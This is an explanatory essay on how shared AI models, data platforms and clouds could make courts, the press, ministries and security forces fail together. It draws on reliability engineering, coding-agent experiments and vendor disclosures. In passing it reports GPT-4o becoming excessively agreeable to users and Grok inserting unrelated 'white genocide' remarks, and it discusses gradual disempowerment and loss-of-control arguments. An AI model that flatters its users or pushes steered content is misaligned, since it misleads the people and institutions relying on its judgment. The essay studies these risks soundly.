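# How AI adoption can make courts, press, bureaucracy and security forces fail together

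## What does it mean for courts, press, bureaucracy and security forces to fail together?

Courts, the press, the civil service and the security forces (the police and the armed forces) do different jobs, but each can also obstruct abuses and mistakes by the others. A judge can declare an unlawful order void, a newspaper can expose it, an official can refuse to process it, and an officer can refuse to carry it out. A check is an institution that can expose, refuse or reverse another institution's abuses or mistakes.

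No check works every time. Judges defer, reporters miss things, and officials and officers mostly obey. Having several checks gives protection because, as long as their failures are unrelated, all of them will fail on the same case much less often than any one of them does. Anything that makes the checks more likely to fail together weakens that protection, even if each institution on its own works as well as before.

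A court, a newsroom, a ministry and a police force with little else in common could fail together if they come to rely on the same AI model, database, data center or writing assistant. Institutions staffed by people also fail together. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) notes that checks and balances break down when enough people coordinate or have the same blind spot, so the question is what AI adds to this risk.

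### One order in Seoul

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to demand that martial law end. The Assembly still lacked a quorum when Yoon told commanders to "break down the door and pull out those inside", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*.

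*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how some of the people who had to carry out the martial law order were the first to resist it. The troops' helicopters needed clearance to cross Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang could not get a clear answer about the purpose of the flight and refused clearance three times, starting 19 minutes after the declaration. His refusals delayed the troops by about 40 minutes. Soldiers eventually broke windows and entered the National Assembly building, but they fired no shots, and at 01:02 the lawmakers voted to demand an end to martial law. At the military's counterintelligence command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers because nobody had specified a criminal allegation. The court later found that troops had nevertheless controlled access to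 the commission's building, taken duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system.

Less is known about resistance among civilian officials. The president called Hong Jang-won, deputy chief of the intelligence service, to ask for help with arrests, and Hong did not act on the request. Ryu Hyuk, inspector general at the Ministry of Justice, resigned and said he would not comply with martial law orders, as The Asia Business Daily's *'Anti-Martial Law Resignation' Ryu Hyuk* reported. He was the only civil servant to resign, according to The Star's *How South Korea's brief martial law upended lives* (2025). Others may have deliberately worked slowly, which leaves less evidence than a resignation.

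Yoon's decree also put all media under military control. The army announced the controls at 11:28 p.m. but took no immediate steps to enforce them, according to ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*. An opposition politician livestreamed his drive to parliament and urged citizens to follow. Kim Baek-young, a sociologist quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *From Martial Law Declaration to Approval of Martial Law Lift Request*, thought media control had probably been easier 45 years earlier, before people could share events in real time. The interior minister had passed on Yoon's orders to cut water and electricity to critical news organizations, but Newsday reported that nobody carried them out because martial law ended so quickly.

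The courts acted last. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. A criminal court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026, and a ruling on his appeal is due on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

All four checks failed in part. Police sealed off parliament, troops got inside, most officials stayed at their desks, and the constitutional ruling came four months later. Parliament, which is not one of the four, ended martial law that night. The Constitutional Court said parliament was able to vote quickly because of citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Who resisted is still disputed. Won praises Colonel Cho Seong-hyun for holding his troops back at a bridge. One special prosecutor considered his conduct passive or a refusal and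 did not charge him, but a second team has since indicted him for taking part in the insurrection, as The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports.

The checks protected the public because they did not all fail at once. The airspace colonel balked at a missing flight purpose, the lawyers at a missing allegation, and the intelligence deputy at an order that made no sense to him. None of them relied on the others' judgment. Suppose instead that the airspace desk, the legal office and a newsroom had each asked an AI assistant whether the decree was lawful, and that all three assistants ran on one model that accepted it as lawful. Their judgments would have been less independent. This did not happen in Seoul; the example only illustrates the mechanism.

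### Common causes, cascades and shared failure points

A common-cause failure happens when several parts of a system fail because of one shared cause. If a court and a newspaper use translation tools that run on the same model, and both tools drop the word "not" from the same foreign document, the two institutions have suffered a common-cause failure, even though neither influenced the other.

A cascade is a failure that starts in one part and spreads as each part passes it on to the next. For example, a police transcription tool gets a suspect's words wrong, the prosecutor trusts the transcript and quotes it, the judge relies on the prosecutor, and the newspaper reports the judgment.

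Both can begin at a shared failure point, which is a component, rule, supplier or habit whose failure affects several institutions at once. For example, one data center might host both a court's filing system and a police force's records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the closely related "single point of failure", where a critical function depends on one source, facility or path. It gives two examples from outside AI. The restaurant chain KFC relied on one depot, and an automatic flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX took its readings from one sensor.

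Cascades and common-cause failures call for different remedies. Anyone along the line can stop a cascade by going back to the original, in this case the recording of the interview. This helps much less in a common-cause failure. A judge who checks the police transcript against the recording with a tool that runs on the same model may get the same mishearing, and will then take it for confirmation.

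### Where an AI product can fail

The legal research assistant a clerk uses is an application, usually built on a foundation model, a large AI model that is trained on broad data and serves as the base for many different products. The application may also draw on a data platform that joins records from many databases. All of this typically runs on a cloud, meaning computers that a supplier rents out from its data centers. Two applications from different vendors can therefore run on much the same underlying technology.

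A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A fault in one model can reach every application that depends on it. Buying from different developers may not fully solve the problem, because separately developed models can process information in similar ways and so share weaknesses. When many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. *AI in Government*, an essay by the blogger prue (2025), extends the concern to contractors such as Palantir, which sit between the models and several government agencies at once, and to the Nvidia chips on which most advanced AI runs. The essay argues that dependence could build up in these places, but it doesn't measure how dependent governments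 have become.

A shared AI system can fail its users in four ways: it stops, it errs, it is compromised, or it is steered.

An AI system that stops working is the easiest failure to notice, because staff see a blank screen and look for another way to work, if one still exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organizations that keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off but have no workable alternative to it. Fallback systems and staff who still know the old procedure make an interruption less disruptive.

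A system errs when it runs normally and gives wrong or bad answers. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable, which the company attributed to changes in its training signals, including the use of up and down votes from users. According to prue, OpenAI admitted that it had no specific test for this before release. An assistant with that fault would be a poor adviser both to a minister who had already made a decision and to the judge reviewing it.

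A system is compromised when someone without authority over it tampers with it or takes control of it. It is steered when someone who has that authority, or has leverage over those who do, deliberately changes how it behaves. Users may be unable to tell which has happened. Also in 2025, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. Prue accepts that tampered instructions or a technical quirk could be the cause, and suspects that a person was involved. The uncertainty is itself a problem for an institution that relies on such a tool, because an error calls for repair, a compromise for security work, and steering for a different supplier.

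During an outage, people at least know to stop relying on the tool. The tool keeps running when it makes errors or when someone has compromised or steered it, so a check that depends on it can still appear to work.

The channels through which AI could link the four institutions' failures work at different layers, and one is outside the AI product itself.

| Channel | Layer | How institutions could fail together |
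|---|---|---|
| Same or similar models | Model | Several institutions make the same mistake on the same case |
| Errors in a case file | Application | One institution's tool errs and the next institution relies on the output |
| Shared data platform | Data platform | A wrong or altered record reaches every agency that searches for it |
| Shared cloud or software supplier | Cloud, application | Several institutions lose their tools in the same hour |
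| Shared vulnerability | Any layer | One method of attack works against several institutions |
| Shared behavior rules | Model | One decision changes or withdraws the tool for everyone |
| Shared writing assistant | Application | Drafts, and perhaps the reasoning in them, grow alike |
| Adoption at the same time | Budgets, law and procurement | Institutions acquire the same weakness, and lose the old method, together |

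Errors passed along in a case file form a cascade. The other channels mostly produce common-cause failures, but any of them can also start a cascade.

### The argument from human participation

Much of the concern about AI and the state goes back to a broader claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's labor, judgment and cooperation, so they have to keep people tolerably well off and willing. If AI takes over the work, the systems need people less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people's ability to steer them to weaken as a result.

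They argue that the state depends on people in three ways. A government funded by taxes has reason to keep its citizens productive, whereas "rentier states", funded by oil or similar revenue, are under less pressure to listen to them. A government also needs its security forces. It cannot do too much harm to the population its soldiers come from, and the soldiers can refuse orders, individually or together. Finally, people write, interpret and enforce the law, and they can use their discretion to apply it less harshly. AI could replace people in all these roles, and rulers have a motive to let it, because an AI system under their control would not build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

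Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that societal systems will keep one another in line. First, influence between systems can serve bad ends as readily as good ones, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and culture. Second, using one system to fix a problem in another can create a new problem. For example, a state that hands out the wealth from AI gains leverage over the citizens who live on it. The third reason is the closest to common-cause failure. The incentives to replace people act on each system separately, so all of them can change in the same direction without anyone coordinating it.

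The paper argues from mechanisms and historical analogies, and it leaves much unproved. It analyzes whole economies, cultures and states, so it does not show that a court and a newspaper in one country would weaken together, or how quickly. It also lists as open questions where the critical thresholds lie and how to tell helpful assistance from the displacement of human influence. The argument does not require an AI system with intentions of its own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

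Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about AI replacing people. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of imperial China to examine officials who keep their posts but work from an AI system's summaries and drafts. Emperors kept the right to decide, but the people who sorted and drafted their documents gained much of the power. Niu thinks AI tools that retrieve, rank and draft could come to hold the same position. In country data for 2016–2024, higher state capacity and more digital administration were correlated with fewer publicly visible AI failures. Niu reads this as consistent with governments dealing with failures internally, but better-run states may just have fewer failures. If Niu's reading is right, the press could lose sight of official errors even if it adopted no AI itself.

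Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these accounts barely organize or fight back, although historically they often have. The resistance to martial law in Seoul supports this objection, since citizens went to parliament and lawmakers climbed fences to vote. It also supports the accounts' premise that a state's need for human cooperation restrains it, because some of the resistance came from people whose cooperation the martial law order required. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons could leave room for that kind of disobedience.

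## How do engineers calculate the risk of a shared failure?

Nuclear power plants keep backups for their most important equipment, so if one cooling pump fails to start, a second can take over. If each pump fails once in a hundred attempts and the failures are unrelated, engineers can multiply the two chances to find that both pumps will fail together once in ten thousand attempts. But a design error in that type of pump, or debris in the water that feeds both, can disable the two on the same day. Engineers have spent more than 30 years working out how to include such events in their risk calculations.

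Engineers' methods can show how much protection a country can lose when its courts, newspapers, ministries and police forces share a point of failure, but they can't give a reliable number for any real country.

### Root causes, coupling factors and defenses

Engineers describe a common-cause failure by its root cause, the reason a part failed, and its coupling factor, the feature that exposed other parts to the same cause. For example, a technician might leave a valve shut because of a mistake in the maintenance manual. The mistake is the root cause. If technicians use the same manual for the valves on every backup line, the shared manual is the coupling factor, and the plant may lose all its backups instead of one.

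A defense can remove the root cause or weaken the coupling. The plant could correct the manual, or have different crews service the lines on different days, so that somebody notices the first shut valve before anyone touches the second. When the court's and the newspaper's translation tools drop the same "not", the developer can fix the shared model, which removes the root cause, or the court can switch to a different model, which weakens the coupling. Fixing the model removes only the known fault, while switching may also protect against faults nobody has found yet, if the new model doesn't share them.

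The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, asks its analysts to identify groups of parts with a high potential for failing together. These parts are usually alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A court and a police force have different missions, but if they buy software from the same company, they share a manufacturer, and if that company updates both systems on the same night, they share maintenance too.

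The chance that a failure affects more than one component depends on its cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory estimate this chance from plant records. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, they estimate about a 1.1% chance that a failure disables two pumps. The chance is 1.5% when the cause is a design, manufacturing or installation error, and 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as debris or extreme temperatures.

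### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include a shared cause in the calculation. Engineers assume that a fraction β (beta) of each part's failures happen when all the parts fail at once, and that the remaining failures happen independently.

Take four checks that each miss 10% of abuses. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss the same abuse is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Now let β = 0.1, so that one in ten of each check's misses has a cause that blinds all four. Each check still misses 10% of abuses, 1% for the shared reason and 9% for reasons of its own. The chance that all four miss becomes

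0.01 + 0.09⁴ ≈ 0.01007

or about 1 in 100. A hundred times as many abuses now escape everyone, although no single institution has become worse at its job.

In general, if each of n checks misses a share Q of abuses, the chance that all of them miss is approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows. The first doesn't depend on n at all, so once shared causes dominate, adding another check achieves almost nothing:

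| Share of misses with a shared cause (β) | All four checks miss | All five checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 990 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |

Even a β of one in a thousand doubles the number of abuses that escape four checks. Shared failures also reduce the benefit of improving every check. If each check's miss rate falls from 10% to 5%, four independent checks would together miss a sixteenth as many abuses as before. With β = 0.1, they would miss about half as many as before.

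The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every part or none. A cloud outage might stop a court and a police force but leave a newspaper running, so nuclear analysts mostly use models with more parameters. One is the alpha-factor model, in which αₖ is the share of failure events that involve exactly k parts. The 1.1% figure for pumps is an α₂. For four checks, an analyst would need data to make separate estimates for two, three and four failing together. The NRC also warns that uncertainties in this kind of modeling can lead analysts to overestimate the risk of shared failure.

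### When the case itself is hard

In the beta-factor model, parts fail together only when something strikes all of them, such as a bad batch, a faulty update or an outage. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that parts can also fail together because the same cases are hard for all of them, even if they share nothing else. They studied computer programs that separate teams write to the same specification, but the reasoning applies to anyone who has to judge the same cases. For example, an unlawful payment that passes through six shell companies is hard for both an auditor and a reporter to spot.

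Let θ (theta) be the chance that a check fails on a given case. It is low for easy cases and high for hard ones. Suppose that two checks work separately, so that on any given case one check's failure doesn't affect the other's. The chance that both fail on that case is then θ × θ, or θ². To get the overall rate, average θ² over all cases. The average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance, so

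P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies from case to case. Independence would give p² alone. The two are equal only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of cases are easy, with each check having a probability θ = 0.01 of failing, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. Each check fails on 5.9% of cases overall. If the checks failed independently, both would fail on 0.059², or 0.35%, of cases. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, which is seven times as high. Nearly all the joint failures are hard cases. If one check has missed a case, the chance that the other missed it too is therefore 43%, up from 5.9%.

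Adding more checks helps here, unlike in the beta-factor model, because each additional check has an even chance of catching a hard case. With four such checks, about 1 case in 160 would get past all of them, far more than the roughly 1 in 80,000 you would get by multiplying their failure rates.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the result in 1989 to parts that work by different methods, for which different cases may be hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the general form as

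P(both fail) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where b and t are the two parts' chances of failing on a given case and E stands for the average over cases. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both. If both chances equal θ, the covariance is Var(θ) and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's. If the cases that are hard for one part tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair does better than independence.

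Suppose a court struggles with one tenth of cases, perhaps because nobody affected has the right to sue, and a newspaper struggles with a different tenth, perhaps because the documents are too technical. Each fails half the time on its own hard cases and 1% of the time on everything else. Each still fails on 5.9% of cases overall, but both fail on the same case only about 0.11% of the time, less than a third of the rate if their failures were independent.

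Suppose the court and the newspaper both start to rely on one AI model for their first reading of documents, and the same tenth of cases becomes hard for both. Joint failures rise from 0.11% to 2.5%, more than twentyfold. If the two tools always gave identical answers and neither institution looked further, joint failures would reach 5.9%. Either way, each institution's own failure rate stays at 5.9%, so evaluating either one alone would not reveal the increase in joint failures.

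Ghanem makes a similar argument about software security, where AI models increasingly write code, defend it and test it for weaknesses. Under software verification standards, a reviewer should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two organizations can meet all three conditions but license the same model, and so share its blind spots. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view has also lost independence. Ghanem reports no experiment and presents the claim that AI builders, defenders and testers fail together as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested for all three roles at once. Researchers have tested the narrower question of whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

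### Programs written by people and by AI agents

Some safety engineers commission several versions of a program from separate teams, run them side by side and take the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption. They had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which takes radar readings and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on one million random inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post comparing the experiment with a recent repeat. A follow-up analysis by the same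 team traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in the geometry.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that can write, run and correct programs with little supervision. They gave the agents the original specification and combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases and were then tested on a million random inputs. Although 27 of the 48 programs never failed, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

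Using different agent tools often didn't prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues looked at 158 pairs of programs that came from different tools and had each failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from one geometry problem. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which calls for the smallest circle that covers them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, so the program wrongly concludes that the points don't fit.

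The excess over independence was about tenfold for the students and nearly fourfold for the agents, but this doesn't mean the agents failed more independently, because the expected number of shared failures depends on how many programs are in the pool and how often each one fails. When Ron and colleagues looked at one programming language at a time, the excess ranged from 17-fold to 155-fold. Comparing error rates would also be unfair. Shape of Code points out that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than Knight and Leveson's, which may be because Knight and Leveson used students.

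Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and let each group vote. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, while groups failed on an average of 131. 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that caused more than half of the single-program failures. Voting did little to correct the shared geometry mistake, because in many groups two or three members had made it. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, almost as many as a typical program with that mistake.

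One specification with a known geometric trap might give an unusual result, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 contest problems. The researchers had twelve models write programs for these problems in five languages, and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance, which is F₁F₂/T if one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the figure was 72%.

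They also measured how much of the benefit of redundancy remained. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five raised this to 91%. This increase was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model, and 69% for the best pair of models, which had the least similar failures. Changing the programming language made a small difference, and changing the instructions made almost none, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions.

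Failures that look different can also share a cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of those patterns came from a single misconception about the task. Someone who looked only at the outputs might have taken them for unrelated errors.

Part of the overlap in both AI experiments is probably due to the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, in which some tests are harder than others for any programmer. The researchers' formulas for chance overlap treat all tests as equally hard, though Nogueira and colleagues partly corrected for this by analyzing edge cases separately. Comparing programs from one model with programs from several tells us more about AI, because both groups faced the same problems. The comparison suggests that sharing a model adds to the overlap, and that using different models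 removes only some of it.

The twelve models in this experiment didn't include the largest available, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. The stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, but Ghanem cites work that found models' errors becoming more alike as capability rises. Writing a program is also quite different from judging whether an arrest was lawful. Contest problems have one correct answer and a clear specification. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes them a best case for independence, since ambiguity in real work gives programmers more chances to misread it in the same way. Legal and political judgments could instead be more independent than contest solutions, because people and models can disagree in many more ways when there is no single right answer.

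No combination of models in the experiment beat the strongest model working alone. That would be a reason for a government to buy the best system and use it everywhere if honest error were the only danger. But courts and newspapers also exist to stop abuses by whoever runs that system, and a check that person controls can't do this, however accurate it is.

A group of three programs that vote fails when two of them are wrong, whereas one institution can be enough to stop an unlawful order, as when a court annuls an order that the ministry and the police accepted. Institutions can therefore tolerate more individual misses, which is why the calculations for four checks count only the cases that all four miss. This arrangement also produces more false alarms, because one mistaken court or newspaper can hold up a lawful decision.

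### Where the comparison with institutions strains

Nobody has measured β for a country's institutions. The worked example uses 10% figures only because they make the arithmetic easy. Nuclear analysts can count how often pumps fail and how often two fail together, because plants test their pumps and record the results. There is no such record of abuses that the courts, press, civil service and security forces all missed, and any record would omit the abuses that matter most for the calculation, because nobody found them.

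Even with good records, shared failures are hard to estimate because they are rare. The NRC's database contains 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001 and 13 for 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues say that this decline, though good for safety, will make estimates increasingly difficult and may call for a new method. They also say that analysts derive their figures from equipment within one reactor unit, and that some want to apply them across neighboring units. The coupling between units is probably weaker, so this could overstate the risk. A court and a police force have much less in common than two reactors on one site, so applying a β estimated from pumps to them could also overstate the risk.

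β was also above zero before anyone adopted AI. Judges and senior officials may have attended the same law schools, and competing newspapers may depend on the same press release. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without any shared software at all. AI may add to this overlap, but it could also reduce it, if a newsroom used an AI tool to find things in a large leak that both its reporters and the courts would otherwise have missed.

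Unlike pumps, institutions adapt. A newspaper that prints a fabricated quotation from an AI tool may tighten its checking the next day, and a court may ban the tool, which should make a repeat less likely. People who want to avoid scrutiny adapt too. Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over a fixed mix of easy and hard cases, but an official who knows which cases the checks tend to miss can disguise an abuse as one of them. In the example with 90% easy cases, two checks together miss 2.5% of all cases. If every abuse were a hard case, they would miss 25% of abuses.

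Institutions also watch one another. In the formulas, each check examines every case separately, but a court hears only the cases that somebody brings, often after a newspaper or an official has exposed something. If the newspaper misses the story, the court may never hear the case, so their failures are linked even if the two institutions share no tool. The same connection can help the public, as it did in Seoul, where resistance within the security forces made it easier for parliament to act, and no single value of β can describe both effects.

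Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with digital control systems, where one system's failure can disable several components that do different jobs. Ma and colleagues say that analysts should model these dependencies explicitly instead of covering them with a general parameter estimated from hardware failures. For institutions, this would mean recording which models, databases and suppliers each one depends on, and using β only for the dependencies that nobody has identified.

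## Which AI models run inside the software these institutions use?

Part of such a record can be put together from vendors' announcements, ministers' answers in parliament and trade reporting. Product names don't reliably show which models are inside. Software that drafts police reports can rely on the same company's models as the assistant in a judge's copy of Word, while one legal research product may use several companies' models for different tasks. Tracing a product requires identifying the model behind the application and then the cloud that runs the model, and vendors often disclose only some of this information.

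### Draft One and police reports

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, released a tool called Draft One in April 2024. It transcribes audio from an officer's body camera and turns the transcript into a draft police report. The officer then fills in the blanks, reviews the text and signs it.

Axon built Draft One with a service on Microsoft's Azure cloud that gives customers access to OpenAI's models, according to Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024). An Axon manager quoted by Fortune (2024) said it used the same underlying technology as ChatGPT, with the "creativity dial" turned down so that the model would stick to the facts. In January 2026 Axon's product page still named GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. Axon may have changed the model since.

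It is also hard to find out who uses Draft One and for which reports. In 2024, Axon wouldn't tell reporters how many police departments had it. EFF, an American digital-rights group, concluded in July 2025 that police chiefs and outside researchers have no meaningful way to audit its use. A court may therefore know that a police force bought the tool but not which of the reports before it began as AI drafts.

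### Legal research assistants

Lawyers in many countries use research databases from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and its competitor LexisNexis. Both companies now sell AI assistants that search those databases and draft documents, and both use models from several developers.

Thomson Reuters (2026) released a new version of its assistant, CoCounsel Legal, in the United States on August 20, 2026. It is built on Anthropic's toolkit for making AI agents, which suggests that it relies heavily on Anthropic's Claude models, but the announcement doesn't list which model handles which task. TechIntelPro, a trade site, reported that CoCounsel combines Claude with OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. One feature, which can put 100 questions to 10,000 documents, runs on Thomson, a model the company trained itself. Customers' administrators can replace Thomson with another model, according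 to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026).

Thomson Reuters spent $40 million training its own model, Thomson, but started from what it called "a strong open-source foundation", which its announcement didn't name. The company's chief technology officer said this base was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. LawNext (2026) likewise gives Qwen 3.5 as the most recent starting point. But in another post, Thomson Reuters names Snowdon as the base, a model from a laboratory it founded jointly with Imperial College London, and adds that it has changed the base many times. These accounts could all be right if Snowdon is a version of Qwen.

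*Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen to follow a set of written principles that includes journalistic objectivity. This training may have changed the base model a good deal, but a buyer who chose Thomson Reuters to avoid depending on the large AI developers would still want to know how many of Qwen's mistakes and tendencies remain.

LexisNexis is more open about its suppliers. LexisNexis' *General AI in Lexis+® with Protégé* lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three companies have since released newer models, so the list may be out of date. The assistant runs on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé*. Users can choose a model or keep the default setting, "Best Fit", which LexisNexis says selects the best model for each task. Under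 that setting, lawyers on opposite sides of a case might get their answers from the same model or from different ones, and their contracts with LexisNexis would not show which.

Most of what the two companies publish is about law firms and corporate legal departments. CoCounsel has a million users in 107 countries, but Thomson Reuters doesn't say how many of them work in courts. A judge who uses neither product may still depend on one indirectly, when both sides have prepared their arguments with it.

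### GenAI.mil and the US military

The US Department of Defense opened its AI platform, GenAI.mil, to its more than 3 million personnel in December 2025. At first the platform offered only Google's Gemini. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three may handle sensitive unclassified information. Plans to add Claude fell through because of a contract dispute between the department and Anthropic.

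The cloud providers are harder to identify than the models. War Department officials announced the first model as a Google Cloud product. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions authorized government cloud infrastructure but doesn't name the provider. A compliance table from OpenAI shows the required security level only for products on Amazon's government cloud. This suggests that Amazon hosts the military version of ChatGPT, but the table doesn't list that version.

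The department had depended on Anthropic for classified work, which it runs on separate systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of that work had moved to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, regardless of the dispute, he considered it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". Michael worried that a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors. Having several suppliers also lets the military switch if one model fails.

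Having several models available does less to catch wrong answers. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that staff can now get "a first, second and third opinion". But they get a second opinion only if they ask another model, and somebody in a hurry will probably take the first answer.

### Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It can summarize an email thread, draft a letter or take meeting notes. By default, it uses OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, according to Berry (2026).

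In July 2026 Microsoft added a second route, through which requests can go to servers run by OpenAI. Microsoft told administrators in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) that the setting would be off from July 9 and turn on automatically for eligible customers on July 24 unless they opted out. The first model available this way was GPT-5.6, which Microsoft also offered on its own cloud. Berry writes that it's not clear how Copilot uses the models on OpenAI's servers.

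Copilot can also use Claude, depending on where the customer is. Microsoft switches Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers but leaves them off in the European Union and the United Kingdom, because those models fall outside its commitments to process data within the region. Administrators there can switch them on. When Claude came to Copilot in Word in May 2026, Microsoft again left it off by default in the UK. The special clouds for US government customers have neither Anthropic's models nor the ones on OpenAI's servers. Asböck's *OpenAI as a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio* confirms this for the models on OpenAI's servers.

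A default that protects privacy therefore also makes British institutions more likely to depend on the same developer. If a British court and newspaper both keep Microsoft's default settings, both are probably using OpenAI's models. Most American newspapers with Copilot would have Claude as an alternative, but an American court on one of the government clouds would not.

| Product | Models | Cloud | What remains unclear |
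|---|---|---|---|
| Draft One | OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, as of January 2026 | Microsoft | The current model, and how many police forces use it |
| CoCounsel Legal | Thomson for bulk document review; Claude, GPT and Gemini for other work | Unclear | Which model does which task |
| Lexis+ with Protégé | Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and Amazon | Which model "Best Fit" chooses |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | OpenAI's by default, with Claude as an option | Mainly Microsoft, with some requests going to OpenAI's servers | Each customer's settings |
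| GenAI.mil | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | Google for Gemini | The clouds for ChatGPT and Grok |

All five products use or offer OpenAI's models, and at least three run partly on Microsoft's cloud. This doesn't mean that all five run the same model. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.6 are several generations apart, and a change to one needn't affect the other. Institutions have the most in common when they use the same product with the same settings, and several in the United Kingdom use Copilot.

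### One assistant across British institutions

The Judicial Office, which supports judges in England and Wales, bought 300 Copilot licenses in July 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts* (2025), a ministerial answer from that October. The licenses were for "leadership judges", who include the Lady Chief Justice (the head of the judiciary), appeal judges, tribunal presidents and the chief magistrate. In a second answer that November, the ministry said more broadly that judges, "like civil servants within the Ministry of Justice", had received secure versions of Copilot.

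The Judicial Office is part of the Ministry of Justice. The minister stressed that judges are constitutionally independent and make their own rules for using AI, and they have done so. But the people who bought the judges' AI tool work for a ministry whose decisions those judges may have to review. Although the court and the ministry have different missions, they use AI from the same company and, to some extent, share a purchasing department.

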